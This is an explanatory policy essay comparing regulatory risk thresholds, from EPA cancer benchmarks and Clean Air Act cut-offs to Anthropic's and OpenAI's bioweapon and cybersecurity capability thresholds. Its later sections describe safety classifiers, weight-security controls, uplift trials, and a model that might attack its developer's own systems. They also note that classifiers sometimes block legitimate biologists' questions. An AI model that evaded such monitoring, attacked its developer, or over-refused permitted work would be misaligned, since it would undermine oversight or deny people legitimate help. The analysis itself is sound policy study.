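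The lower level for small groups was also new. Before 1980, according to Travis and colleagues, people generally agreed that agencies could ignore a risk only if it was below one in a million, however few people it affected. The decisions that disregarded larger risks to small groups all came after 1983, so some of the practice behind the EPA's 1989 benchmark was only a few years old.

Sadowitz and Graham (1995), in *A Survey of Residual Cancer Risks*, looked at the risk that remains when everyone obeys the rules. They went through federal and state laws, regulations and guidance, and found levels of regulatory importance from one in 100 to one in 100 million. The following are some of the federal figures they report:

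| Programme | Lifetime cancer risk permitted or used as a trigger |
|---|---|
| Radon in homes (advice only) | 1 in 100 |
| Public exposure from routine operation of nuclear plants | 3.5 in 1,000 |
| Storage and disposal of spent nuclear fuel | 5 in 10,000 |
| Hazardous air pollution, most exposed person | 1 in 10,000 |
| Cleanup of abandoned waste sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million |
| Classifying a waste as hazardous | 1 in 100,000 |
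| Drug residues in meat | 1 in a million |

Some of these differences are smaller than they look. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses nuclear plants, set limits that operators could easily meet and then required them to do better where practical, while the EPA set ambitious limits and granted exemptions. In 1993 the two agencies concluded that these approaches had largely the same practical effect, though their stated limits differed by a factor of about ten. The figures also rest on different assumptions about exposure. For example, the EPA defended its limit for spent fuel by pointing out that it covered the dose to the whole body, whereas its air pollution limits covered only one route of exposure.

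Other differences are harder to explain. The EPA classified a waste as hazardous if its risk was above one in 100,000, but would take a waste off the list only if the risk was below one in a million. A new waste with a risk of one in 500,000 would therefore not be listed, although one already on the list would stay there. Sadowitz and Graham doubted that the statutes required such results, since most statutes contain no numbers. They thought that strong personalities and bureaucratic habits had shaped the limits at least as much as Congress had. They still did not want one number for every programme, because the number of people exposed, the quality of the evidence and the cost of control vary too much.

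Their findings are compatible with those of Travis and colleagues. An agency can be fairly predictable about which risks it regulates, but the remaining risk can still vary widely from rule to rule because cost and technology determine how much each rule can reduce it.

Agencies also weighed costs where the law did not clearly allow it. In *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, Van Houtven and Cropper used statistical models to test what predicted the EPA's decisions under three statutes, only two of which required it to balance costs against benefits. Costs and benefits helped predict the decisions under all three, though the amount the EPA was implicitly willing to spend to prevent a cancer varied widely. They also found that the 1987 ruling effectively curtailed this balancing, which suggests that the two-step procedure changed the agency's decisions as well as its explanations for them.

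### California makes businesses prove that a risk is small

In 1986 California's voters approved Proposition 65, which requires businesses to warn people before exposing them to chemicals on a state list of carcinogens and reproductive toxins. A business does not have to warn about a carcinogen if it can prove that the exposure poses "no significant risk", which the state defines as a lifetime cancer risk below one in 100,000. According to Sadowitz and Graham, the state allows exceptions where a chemical prevents a greater danger, as chlorine does in drinking water.

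Since the benzene ruling, OSHA cannot tighten its limit when evidence is missing, but a business in California has to post a warning in that situation. Private citizens and groups can sue a business that fails to warn, and they keep a quarter of any penalty.

The law gives businesses a reason to find out what is in their products, and some have changed their products as a result. In 2008 several makers of potato crisps settled a case with the state by agreeing to reduce acrylamide, a chemical that forms when starchy food is fried, baked or roasted. But a warning costs almost nothing, while proving that a risk is below one in 100,000 takes laboratory tests, expert witnesses and perhaps a trial. There is also no penalty for a needless warning, so businesses put them on car parks, hotels and many ordinary goods. Because customers see the same warning everywhere, they cannot use it to tell which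 risks are serious.

Acrylamide causes cancer in laboratory animals, and California's warning threshold for it is 0.2 micrograms a day. A portion of chips can contain 100 times as much. In 2010 a small non-profit group sued Starbucks and other coffee sellers for not warning customers about the acrylamide in their coffee. A Los Angeles judge ruled against the companies in 2018 because they had not proved that coffee's health benefits justified a higher limit. In 2019 the state exempted coffee by regulation, because studies had not found that coffee drinkers got more cancer.

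The exemption did not cover other foods. In May 2025 a federal judge ruled that requiring cancer warnings for acrylamide in food violated the First Amendment, because scientists disagree about whether dietary acrylamide causes cancer in people. The state can put the burden of proof on a business when it sets an exposure limit, but doing so is harder to justify when the state requires the business to make a public statement that may be untrue.

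### Reviewing the risk that remains

The EPA's two-step procedure was slow, because the agency had to build a separate case for each pollutant. It listed only eight hazardous air pollutants between 1970 and 1990. Congress then listed 191 itself and required the EPA to start by setting technology-based standards, under which existing plants must at least match the average of the cleanest 12 percent in their category. Within eight years of setting such a standard, the EPA must review the risk that remains. If the most exposed person still has a cancer risk of one in a million or more, it must issue a further standard that provides an ample margin of safety.

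Congress cited the EPA's 1989 benzene notice, by its page number in the Federal Register, instead of defining that margin itself. The citation gave the EPA's benchmark a firmer legal basis than OSHA's one in a thousand, which is only a policy.

A federal court considered what the review required in a dispute over 238 plants that make or use synthetic organic chemicals. In 2006 the EPA found that some people near the plants had a cancer risk above one in a million. Nobody's risk was above one in 10,000, although it was exactly that high at two plants. The EPA left the standard unchanged. Environmental groups argued that the law required it to reduce everyone's risk to one in a million. The D.C. Circuit disagreed in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2008), holding that a risk above one in a million requires the EPA to reconsider a standard but does not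 dictate the result. The judges called the provision a "deliberately ambiguous compromise" between a Senate bill with a fixed limit for carcinogens and a House bill without one.

The groups also objected that the EPA had relied on a questionnaire run by the industry's trade association, but the court let the review stand. The court's reading of the law rested partly on the deference to agencies that the Supreme Court ended in 2024. Earlier rulings based on that deference remain precedents, but an agency defending a new interpretation must now persuade judges that it is the best one.

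The law requires the EPA to review remaining risk only once, but to review the available technology at least every eight years. This became a problem in 2016, when the agency concluded that ethylene oxide, a gas that some of the same chemical plants emit, was a far more potent carcinogen than it had thought. Some plants now exceeded the benchmark, even though it had not changed. The EPA chose to do a second risk review, and in 2024 it tightened the rules for about 200 plants. In July 2025 President Trump gave many of them two more years to comply, under a clause that allows exemptions when the necessary technology is unavailable and national security is at stake.

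## When does one source "contribute significantly" to pollution?

The EPA could estimate how much benzene a single plant added to its neighbours' air, but many other harms have thousands of causes, and anyone responsible for one cause can argue that their share is too small to matter. For some of these harms, the Clean Air Act regulates only those who "contribute significantly", but Congress did not say how large a contribution must be to qualify. For pollution that drifts across state lines, the EPA has used a cut-off of 1 percent of the air quality standard. For greenhouse gases, it briefly used 3 percent of US emissions, and it later proposed that even power plants, which emit about a quarter of the total, do not contribute significantly.

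### Pollution from upwind states

The EPA sets national air quality standards for ozone, fine particles and a few other pollutants, and each state has to meet them. A state can fail because of pollution from power plants hundreds of miles upwind, so the Clean Air Act's "good neighbor" provision requires states to prohibit emissions that contribute significantly to another state's failure.

In 2011 the EPA issued a rule for 27 upwind states. As the Supreme Court described it in *EPA v. EME Homer City Generation, L. P.* (2014), the rule had two steps:

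1. The EPA estimated how much each upwind state added to pollution in places that had trouble meeting a standard. A state that added less than 1 percent of the standard everywhere had no further duty.
2. For the other states, the EPA worked out how much pollution power plants could eliminate at different costs per ton. It then chose a cost and required each state to make all the cuts available at that price or less.

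Suppose the standard for ozone is 70 parts per billion (ppb), which makes the cut-off 0.7 ppb, and a downwind city has 74 ppb. State A adds 0.72 ppb to the city's air and State B adds 0.68 ppb. The difference is probably smaller than the error in the model, but State A goes on to the second step and State B doesn't have to cut anything. If the EPA sets the price at $1,500 a ton and State A's plants can remove 8,000 tons of pollution for that or less, the state must remove 8,000 tons. If its plants already have modern equipment and any further cut would cost more than $1,500 a ton, State A doesn't have to remove anything either.

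State B may have old plants that could cut their pollution cheaply, but the rule gives them no reason to do so. Ten states like State B would together add 6.8 ppb, more than the 4 ppb by which the city exceeds the standard, and all ten would be exempt. A cut-off for a shared harm therefore has to be low enough that the exempt sources together add little pollution. The EPA says it chose 1 percent after modelling the particular pollutants the rule covers.

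### Why the Supreme Court accepted the use of cost

A federal appeals court struck down the 2011 rule because it thought each state should cut pollution in proportion to its contribution. In April 2014 the Supreme Court reversed that decision by six votes to two. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that the Act did not specify how to divide responsibility among states that had caused a problem together.

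Under proportional cuts, three states that add 10, 6 and 4 ppb to a city 5 ppb over the limit would cut their contributions by 2.5, 1.5 and 1 ppb. But each state also pollutes other places, alongside different neighbours and in different proportions, so a cut that is right for one city will be too large or too small for another. A single price per ton avoids this problem and achieves the same overall reduction more cheaply. Ginsburg also considered it fairer, because states that had already paid for cleaner plants would have fewer cheap cuts left to make. However, the Court ruled that the EPA could not make a state cut more than all its downwind neighbours needed to meet the standard, or reduce its contribution to below the 1 percent cut-off.

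Justice Antonin Scalia objected in his dissent that the EPA had read cost into a provision about amounts of pollution. The government had argued that a state's "significant" contribution could mean whatever amount "highly cost-effective controls" would remove. This reading of the word is strained, since a ton of pollution does no more harm because it is cheap to prevent. Cost is easier to defend as a way to divide the required reductions among states already found to contribute more than a threshold amount.

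One weakness of the method is that each state's duty depends on what the others do. In June 2024 the Supreme Court blocked a later plan for ozone because the EPA had not adequately explained whether the required cuts would still make sense if many of the original 23 states dropped out.

### The 3 percent rule for greenhouse gases

A ton of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. The EPA regulates greenhouse gases from industry under section 111 of the Clean Air Act, which covers any category of source that "causes, or contributes significantly to" air pollution that endangers health or welfare. When the EPA first limited carbon dioxide from new power plants in 2015, it argued that it needed no separate significance finding for that gas, because it had already listed these plants as significant polluters in the 1970s.

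The EPA changed its mind in 2020 and decided that it needed both a separate finding and criteria for making one. It published the criteria on 13 January 2021, a week before President Trump's first term ended. Under *Pollutant-Specific Significant Contribution Finding for Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (2021), a category that emitted 3 percent or less of all US greenhouse gases was automatically insignificant.

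| Category | Share of US emissions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants that burn fossil fuels | 27% | Significant |
| Oil and gas production, refineries, industrial boilers | 2.5% to 3% each | Insignificant |
| Landfills, iron and steel | 1% to 1.5% each | Insignificant |

The EPA found no categories between 3 and 25 percent, so a cut-off of 5, 10 or 20 percent would have had the same result. A cut-off of 2 percent would have added three major industries. The agency said it had looked for natural breaks in the list and found one above these three industries and another below them. It chose the higher break because the lower one would have raised the share of stationary-source emissions covered from 43 to 56 percent, which it called a relatively modest increase. But the lower break would have covered nearly a third more emissions, and a gap in the list doesn't show how much harm the sources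 on either side of it do.

The circumstances suggest that officials chose the number to get a particular result, though this is hard to prove. The oil and gas industry fell just below the threshold, and four months earlier the EPA had decided that limits on the industry's greenhouse gases were unnecessary. The agency also had trouble explaining why it used 3 percent here and 1 percent for smog. It argued that a higher figure was appropriate because greenhouse gases lack the local, short-term effects of other pollutants. That is a reason to use a different test, but not a more lenient one, because spreading the harm over the whole planet does not make it smaller.

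The rule also made it easier to exempt an industry than to regulate one. A category below 3 percent was exempt without further analysis, but for a category only somewhat above 3 percent, the EPA would consider other factors, such as whether its emissions were already falling and whether regulation would drive production abroad. The EPA also ruled out adding categories together. Oil and gas, refineries and boilers jointly emitted 7.5 to 9 percent of the national total, but each counted as insignificant. By the same logic, power plants would have been insignificant too if they had been split into ten equal categories of 2.7 percent.

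The rule took effect on 15 March 2021. Two days later, the EPA (2021), now under President Biden, asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down. The agency admitted that it had never given the public a chance to comment on the cut-off. In a footnote to its 2018 proposal, it had asked whether it needed a new finding for each pollutant, but the proposal had not mentioned any cut-off. Nobody opposed the request to strike down the rule, and the court granted it on 5 April.

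Joseph Goffman, the acting head of the EPA's air office, also criticised the 3 percent threshold itself in a declaration to the court. He said that the agency had justified it mainly as a way to give industry certainty, although the law's purpose was to protect health and welfare. The agency had not considered how much industry would need to cut emissions to reduce the harm, he said. It also had fully developed emissions estimates for only two categories, because those were the only ones whose greenhouse gases it had regulated under section 111. It could not easily use its national data for the others, because the data did not directly match the categories in the law. The court never had to decide whether 3 percent was reasonable.

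### How the choice of denominator changes the answer

The 2021 rule contains several figures for the same power plants:

| Compared with | Share from US power plants |
|---|---|
| US stationary sources | 43% |
| All US emissions | 27% |
| Power plants worldwide | 13% |
| All emissions worldwide | 3.6% |

The EPA was not consistent about the denominator. At one point in the notice, it describes the cut-off as 3 percent of emissions from US stationary sources instead of all US emissions. By that measure, oil and gas, refineries, and boilers would each have had a share of between 4 and 5 percent, which is above the cut-off.

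In June 2025, in President Trump's second term, the EPA (2025) proposed to find that power plants do not contribute significantly to dangerous air pollution. It gave three reasons: their emissions were "a small and decreasing part of global emissions", affordable controls were not available, and the administration's priority was to promote the use of fossil fuels. Power plant emissions had fallen somewhat since the 2021 rule, but the main change was that the EPA now compared them with global emissions. Opponents also choose their comparisons, and NRDC's *Cheat Sheet on the EPA’s Repeal of Power Plant Carbon Emissions* points out that the US power industry would be the world's fifth-largest emitter if it were a country.

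A national denominator seems more sensible for a national law, because the EPA can regulate only American sources. But the global share is also relevant, because it determines how much a regulation can achieve. The proposal's other two reasons are harder to defend as part of a significance finding. The Act already requires the EPA to consider cost when it sets a limit for an industry, so the EPA can set a looser limit when controls are expensive without finding the emissions insignificant. A finding that depends on an administration's priorities can also change after every election, even if the emissions stay the same.

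The consequences would also extend beyond electricity. *EPA's Proposal to Eliminate Power Sector GHG Regulations* (Jenks and Dewey, 2025) notes that power plants are the largest stationary source of greenhouse gases in the country, so if they do not contribute significantly, no smaller category can. In January 2021, the D.C. Circuit held that power plants' contribution was significant "under any reasonable threshold or definition". The Supreme Court later reversed part of that decision on other grounds.

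### The repeals of 2026

In February 2026 the EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding, which said that greenhouse gases threaten health and welfare and that vehicles contribute to the problem. The finding was the legal basis for limits on vehicle emissions. The EPA's main argument was that the Clean Air Act gives it no role in controlling emissions that warm the planet, according to *A Supreme Court case may be slowing Trump’s next climate rollback* (Chemnick, 2026).

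The EPA also argued that regulating vehicles would be "futile", which is an argument about significance, although the provision on vehicles requires only that they "contribute" to dangerous pollution. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *Massachusetts v. EPA* in 2007, noting that American vehicles produced about 6 percent of the world's carbon dioxide and that agencies usually tackle large problems in steps.

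States, cities and environmental groups challenged the repeal in the D.C. Circuit. In July 2026 they asked the court to pause the case for 30 days, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* by Menton (2026), a critic of the request. They complained that the EPA had replaced the analysis behind its futility argument after the public had commented, and had used data and methods it had not previously disclosed. By mid-August the parties had not begun filing their main arguments.

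The EPA repealed most of its greenhouse gas limits for power plants on 14 September. The repealed limits, set in 2024, would have required some coal and new gas plants to capture most of their carbon dioxide. In its fact sheet, the EPA (2026) justified the repeal by saying that the technology was not ready and would cost too much, rather than by repeating the 2025 argument about significance. But it also proposed to drop all remaining greenhouse gas limits for power plants, arguing that Congress never gave it the authority to set them and that eliminating all of the industry's carbon dioxide would have "no meaningful effect" on the climate.

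Health and environmental groups sued within days, and 21 states followed, according to *21 States Sue EPA to Reinstate Climate Pollution Rules for Power Plants* (Sorg, 2026). *Power Plant Emissions Repeal Faces States* (Jones, 2026) reported that the repeal was due to take effect on 16 November and that the D.C. Circuit had not ruled on it by early November. The public had until 2 November to comment on the proposal to drop the remaining limits.

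The EPA's position may make it harder for the federal government to protect oil companies from lawsuits. Boulder, Colorado, is suing oil companies for damages from climate change, and the Justice Department has told the Supreme Court that regulating these emissions is the EPA's job, not state courts'. Chemnick reports that lawyers doubt the government can argue this while the EPA denies that it has authority over the emissions.

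### Small shares and the case for a cut-off

In 2021 the EPA calculated that eliminating all US power plant emissions from 2020 onwards would make the world 0.049°C cooler in 2100, and called this a measurable impact. Five years later it said that doing so would have no meaningful effect. The figure is a poor guide to whether to act, whichever description is better. US power plants emit about one twenty-eighth of the world's greenhouse gases, and in the EPA's modelling warming is roughly proportional to emissions. If the world's emissions came from 28 sources of that size, each would therefore add about 0.05°C, and together they would add about 1.4°C. If every source were exempt because its own effect was small, nobody would have to prevent any of that warming. AI policies can have the same problem if they count only the risk that a model adds beyond the risk from models already available.

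The EPA's argument for having some cut-off is better than its argument for 3 percent. If "significantly" means anything, it must exclude some contributions. The agency also warned in 2021 that without criteria it would have "virtually unfettered discretion" and could end up regulating pollutants that industries emit in minor amounts. Companies can use a published number to check whether their industry is above the cut-off, and it makes sense for an agency with limited staff to start with the largest sources. The EPA also had a good reason to use a percentage instead of a fixed tonnage, because as total emissions fall, every industry could drop below a fixed tonnage while the pollution as a whole remained dangerous. But all of these arguments would support a cut-off of 1 or 2 percent just as well.

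A better way to choose the cut-off is to decide how much total emissions have to fall, then set it low enough that the sources above it can deliver that reduction. The rule on upwind states comes closer to this because the air quality standard provides a target. If a city still misses the standard after every covered state has made its cuts, the EPA can see that it needs a lower cut-off or a higher price per ton. The EPA has no equivalent check for greenhouse gases because Congress has never set a national limit on emissions.

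## Biological weapons uplift and Anthropic's 2025 decision to add safeguards

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards against its use in making weapons, although the company had not established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. In a planning trial, people who had the model's help scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. That was slightly below the maximum Anthropic considered acceptable, but too close for the company to rule out that the model had crossed its threshold. Such evidence would not have allowed OSHA to tighten a limit, because the agency must first show that a risk is significant. Anthropic's policy instead called for safeguards unless the company could show that a model was well short of the threshold.

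### The wording of the thresholds

In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic still sets its threshold for known weapons at models that can "significantly help" people with "basic technical backgrounds", and the weapons must have "serious potential for catastrophic damages". OpenAI sets its threshold at "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to a novice, whom it defines as anyone with "a basic relevant technical background". That wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI is rewriting the policy that contains it.

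Neither company specifies how much help is "significant" or "meaningful". Doubling a novice's chance of success could mean raising it from 1 to 2 percent or from 30 to 60 percent, and it is unclear from the wording whether both would count. The companies also define the novice loosely. Anthropic's example of a basic technical background is an undergraduate degree in science or engineering, so a computer science graduate would qualify, but that graduate might not have the "relevant" background that OpenAI requires.

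Google DeepMind derives its threshold from the harm it wants to prevent, so a lot depends on what its staff count as "severe".

Anthropic has defined its threshold for novel weapons more specifically than the phrase "significantly help," which has no explanatory footnote. The novel-weapons threshold covers models that could replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. In footnotes, Anthropic gives hundreds as an example of a small number, and says such a team might have millions of dollars and several recent PhDs. The weapon must be able to cause an event comparable to Covid-19 or worse.

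### How Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4

Anthropic ran trials that compared people using Claude with people using only the internet, because a quiz can test what a model knows but not whether that knowledge is useful to someone. In the trial for Claude Opus 4, described in the model's system card (Anthropic's report on its tests and abilities), groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The model's usual safeguards were off. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans on how well they covered the key steps.

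| Group | Average score | Ratio to internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Anthropic's threat analysis had concluded that a ratio of 5 or more would create "significant additional risk", while 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable. The system card doesn't explain how Anthropic chose either figure, or how to treat a ratio between them. Anthropic considered a written exercise a much weaker proxy for a real attack, but used similar limits for it anyway to be cautious.

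Claude Opus 4 was only just on the acceptable side. If the internet group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.86, and chance could easily produce a three-point difference in groups this small. If ±13 is the standard deviation among nine people in each group, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 1.7 to 3.7. If ±13 is the uncertainty in the average, the interval would be wider. Using the standard deviation reading, the interval for Claude Sonnet 4 ends at about 2.5, which fits Anthropic's conclusion that this model was below the threshold.

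The trial also could not have shown a significant risk by Anthropic's own measure, because no possible score would have reached the upper limit. The internet group scored 25 percent, so a perfect score would have given a ratio of only 4, and a ratio of 5 would have required 125 percent. Anthropic's alternative criterion was a "raw uplift" of 0.8, which would have required 105 percent if it means the difference between the two scores. The result could therefore only reassure Anthropic or leave it in doubt.

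The other tests gave mixed results. Anthropic had the model work through two long virology tasks by itself. It treated a score below 50 percent as ruling the threshold out and a score above 80 percent as evidence that the model had crossed it. Claude Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one task and 72 percent on the other, on measures that allowed five attempts. It beat experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well below Anthropic's limit of 27. Deloitte's biosecurity specialists questioned the model for three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but the model also made critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

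### Acting without a significance finding

Anthropic distinguishes tests that can rule out that a model has crossed a threshold from tests that can show it has. Most of its tests are the first kind, because showing that a model is dangerous is much harder and usually requires trials with people. For Claude Opus 4, the company could rule out the next threshold, which concerned help to state weapons programmes, but not the one that concerned help to people with basic technical backgrounds.

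Under the policy in force at the time, a model needed stronger protections if it had reached a threshold or if Anthropic had "not yet determined" that it was sufficiently far below one. The policy therefore left Anthropic little choice once its tests had failed to settle whether the model was far enough below, although *Activating ASL-3 protections* presents the decision as a proactive step that the policy allowed. Anthropic still had to judge how far below the threshold was far enough.

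The new protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), had two parts. The first was a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor conversations in real time, which blocked a narrow range of requests and answers related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They were meant to stop people from extracting long sequences of useful instructions, not single facts that anyone could look up. The second was a set of more than 100 security controls that protected the model's weights. One limited how fast data could leave the company's systems, so that stealing the weights would take longer and staff would have more time to notice.

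Anthropic had started preparing these measures before it needed them. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the previous model did not require them, but the company expected that a model in the near future might. OpenAI also prepared in advance, writing in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that it expected upcoming models to reach its "High" threshold and was putting protections in place.

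Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if it later found that Claude Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. In its 2026 policy, it instead promises to maintain or strengthen them. By then it had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which probably did cross the threshold, according to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's assessment. A companion summary, *RSP Evaluations*, reports that in a virology trial the control group scored 0.27 on average and people using the new model scored 0.68, a ratio of 2.5. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 was almost the same, but the two trials set different tasks, so the ratios are not directly comparable. Anthropic evidently relied on more than a ratio, since it emphasised in its assessment that the model could give specific information that saved even experts a lot of time.

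### A trial in a working laboratory

Someone who can write a good plan may still fail in the laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested this with 153 people from the Boston area who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including the Claude Opus 4 series without the classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI.

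The participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory from June to August 2025. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff assessed the results without knowing which group each sample came from. Earlier laboratory studies were rare, and most were very short or involved ten people or fewer.

The main measure was whether someone completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), and five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI doing anything from cutting a novice's chances by three quarters to multiplying them by 2.6.

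AI users did better on some of the intermediate measures. About 69 percent of them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of the other group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of AI users completed the step. After seeing the results, the researchers combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95 percent credible interval, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval, ran from 0.74 to 2.62.

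The main result was imprecise because the work was harder than expected. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, and a survey of experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. At the rates they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. An 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would have required about 320 people in each group, four times as many as the trial had.

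The trial makes it unlikely that the models of mid-2025 gave novices a very large advantage in the laboratory. Both intervals end below the 2.8 that Anthropic had called acceptable, but the comparison is rough because Anthropic's figure came from an analysis of the whole path to a weapon, while the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. The trial also shows that written tests predict practical results poorly, since similar models had already beaten experts on biology benchmarks.

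Hong and colleagues' result is much weaker evidence about later models. They warn against treating it as a worst case, partly because people will get better at using AI and developers are building specialised biology tools. Their participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 percent of the AI group never uploaded a picture to one. More training might have helped, but people who used the models more heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

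### From a test score to a real attack

A score of 63 percent in Anthropic's planning trial does not mean that a plan has a 63 percent chance of working. Every participant made critical mistakes, so by a stricter measure neither group had any successes. But ten failures out of ten are still consistent with a fairly high true success rate.

How much a better plan helps an attacker depends on what else the attack requires. Suppose it requires both a sound plan and laboratory skill, and the two are unrelated. If AI makes a sound plan 2.5 times as likely, it also makes overall success 2.5 times as likely, even if it doesn't help with laboratory work. But if the only people with enough laboratory skill are those who could have written the plan themselves, AI help with planning makes almost no difference. Anthropic said it was unsure how much hands-on skill matters compared with theory. Most of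 the experts it surveyed thought hands-on skill was important, but some thought its role as a barrier might be overstated.

The laboratory trial supports both views. Participants found growing cells easier than expected, even without AI, although experts had assumed people usually need a teacher to learn it. Assembling DNA and producing a virus were much harder than expected.

Results for novices may not apply to experts. In the laboratory trial, the models often gave wrong answers about which DNA sequences and materials to use. AI users requested materials sooner than the other group but were no more likely to request the right ones. A trained biologist might have spotted the mistakes and asked better questions, so a trial with novices can underestimate how much a model would help one. Benchmarks that experts write in technical language can overestimate how much a model would help a novice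 who doesn't know what to ask.

Many benchmarks have also become too easy. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests related to biological risk. Epoch AI thought it hard to tell what this meant, but one possibility it considered was that some amateurs were just becoming able to make biological weapons. Claude Opus 4 beat the experts' average of 22.1 percent on a set of virology questions with images, but so had its predecessor, and Anthropic no longer found the test informative. When every new model passes a test, the results can't rule out danger and are only weak evidence of it. A developer that has to show that a model is below a threshold may therefore add safeguards because its tests are outdated.

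Newer tests are harder but have no agreed pass mark. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, OpenAI used a simulation in which the model had to plan and carry out several weeks of laboratory work on harmless organisms. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) reports that OpenAI does not yet have an "indicative threshold" for how much uplift would be concerning. Two experts in pandemic science separately tried to get ideas for new biological threats from a version of the model without safeguards, and found it weak at combining known concepts in new ways.

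Trials with people remain the most direct evidence, but they are uncommon. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (July 2025) compared seven developers and listed such a trial only for Anthropic.

Even a precise ratio would not show how large the risk is. If novices had a one in 100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, multiplying it by 2.8 would make it about one in 36,000. If the chance were one in 1,000, the same ratio would make it about one in 360. Calling 2.8 acceptable therefore requires an estimate of the original risk, which Anthropic's system card doesn't include.

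### Weak evidence and the cost of waiting

Critics can fairly object that Anthropic acted on weak evidence. The planning trial's result fell within the company's own acceptable range, every plan contained critical mistakes, and the later laboratory trial found no clear benefit from AI. If that is enough to trigger safeguards, almost any capable model will trigger them, and it hardly matters where the threshold is. The safeguards also have drawbacks. Anthropic acknowledged that its classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions, which particularly affects biologists.

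A rule that requires precautions when a risk is uncertain can also discourage testing. Businesses in California post cancer warnings on harmless products because posting a warning is cheaper than proving that the risk is small. A developer that already has safeguards in place may likewise see little reason to pay for a large trial when the best outcome would be permission to remove them.

The main reply is that proof would come too late. The laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, and its results appeared in February 2026, nine months after the release of Claude Opus 4. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a newer model before the trial had finished. A company that waited for a conclusive trial would usually learn whether a model had been dangerous only after replacing it. Justice Marshall made a similar point about benzene when he objected that workers would bear the risk while OSHA collected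 its evidence. Omitting safeguards that were needed would also be a much worse mistake than adding unnecessary ones, because a pandemic is irreversible, whereas Anthropic can switch off a classifier it turns out not to need.

For Claude Opus 4, the case for acting was stronger. The safeguards were narrow, largely ready and reversible, and customers could still use the model for nearly everything else. The rule's weakness was that it left Anthropic to decide what "sufficiently far below" meant. The company could have required the upper end of the confidence interval, not just the average, to be below 2.8. If ±13 was a standard deviation, that requirement would have led to the same decisions: safeguards for Claude Opus 4 and none for Claude Sonnet 4. It would also have given Anthropic a reason to run larger trials, much as the benchmark dose method gives chemical companies a reason to test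 more animals.

Acting on doubt is harder to justify when the response is drastic. OpenAI has a higher biological threshold, "Critical", for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could make a biological weapon without human involvement. If a model reaches it, OpenAI's policy requires the company to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. A company that halted development whenever it could not rule out that a model had reached this threshold would give up far more than Anthropic did in 2025, and its managers would have a much stronger incentive to decide that the evidence was reassuring.

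## OpenAI's Astra model and the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold

In August 2026, OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the higher of two levels in the company's Preparedness Framework. Under the framework as written, reaching that level can halt a model's development. OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra and tightened security. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it released the model two days later. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, but it does not appear to have published the new version yet.

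### What High and Critical mean

Under the version of April 2025, a model is High if it significantly increases existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open a new one. The definition of Critical for cybersecurity depends on zero-day exploits, programs that take advantage of a flaw the software's makers don't yet know about. OpenAI attaches different duties to the two levels:

| | High | Critical |
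|---|---|---|
| Ability | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets | Develops zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal |
| Before release | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The same |
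| During development | Security controls, plus safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour if staff use it on a large scale | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |

Safeguards for a model at the Critical threshold start during development because the model could do damage before any customer used it. Someone could steal it, or it could attack the company's own systems.

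The duty to halt development ends once OpenAI has "specified" safeguards that meet a Critical standard, as with the Critical threshold for biology. Since OpenAI writes the specification, it can make the halt as short as it likes. The framework has an appendix on the High standard but does not define the Critical one. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical threshold.

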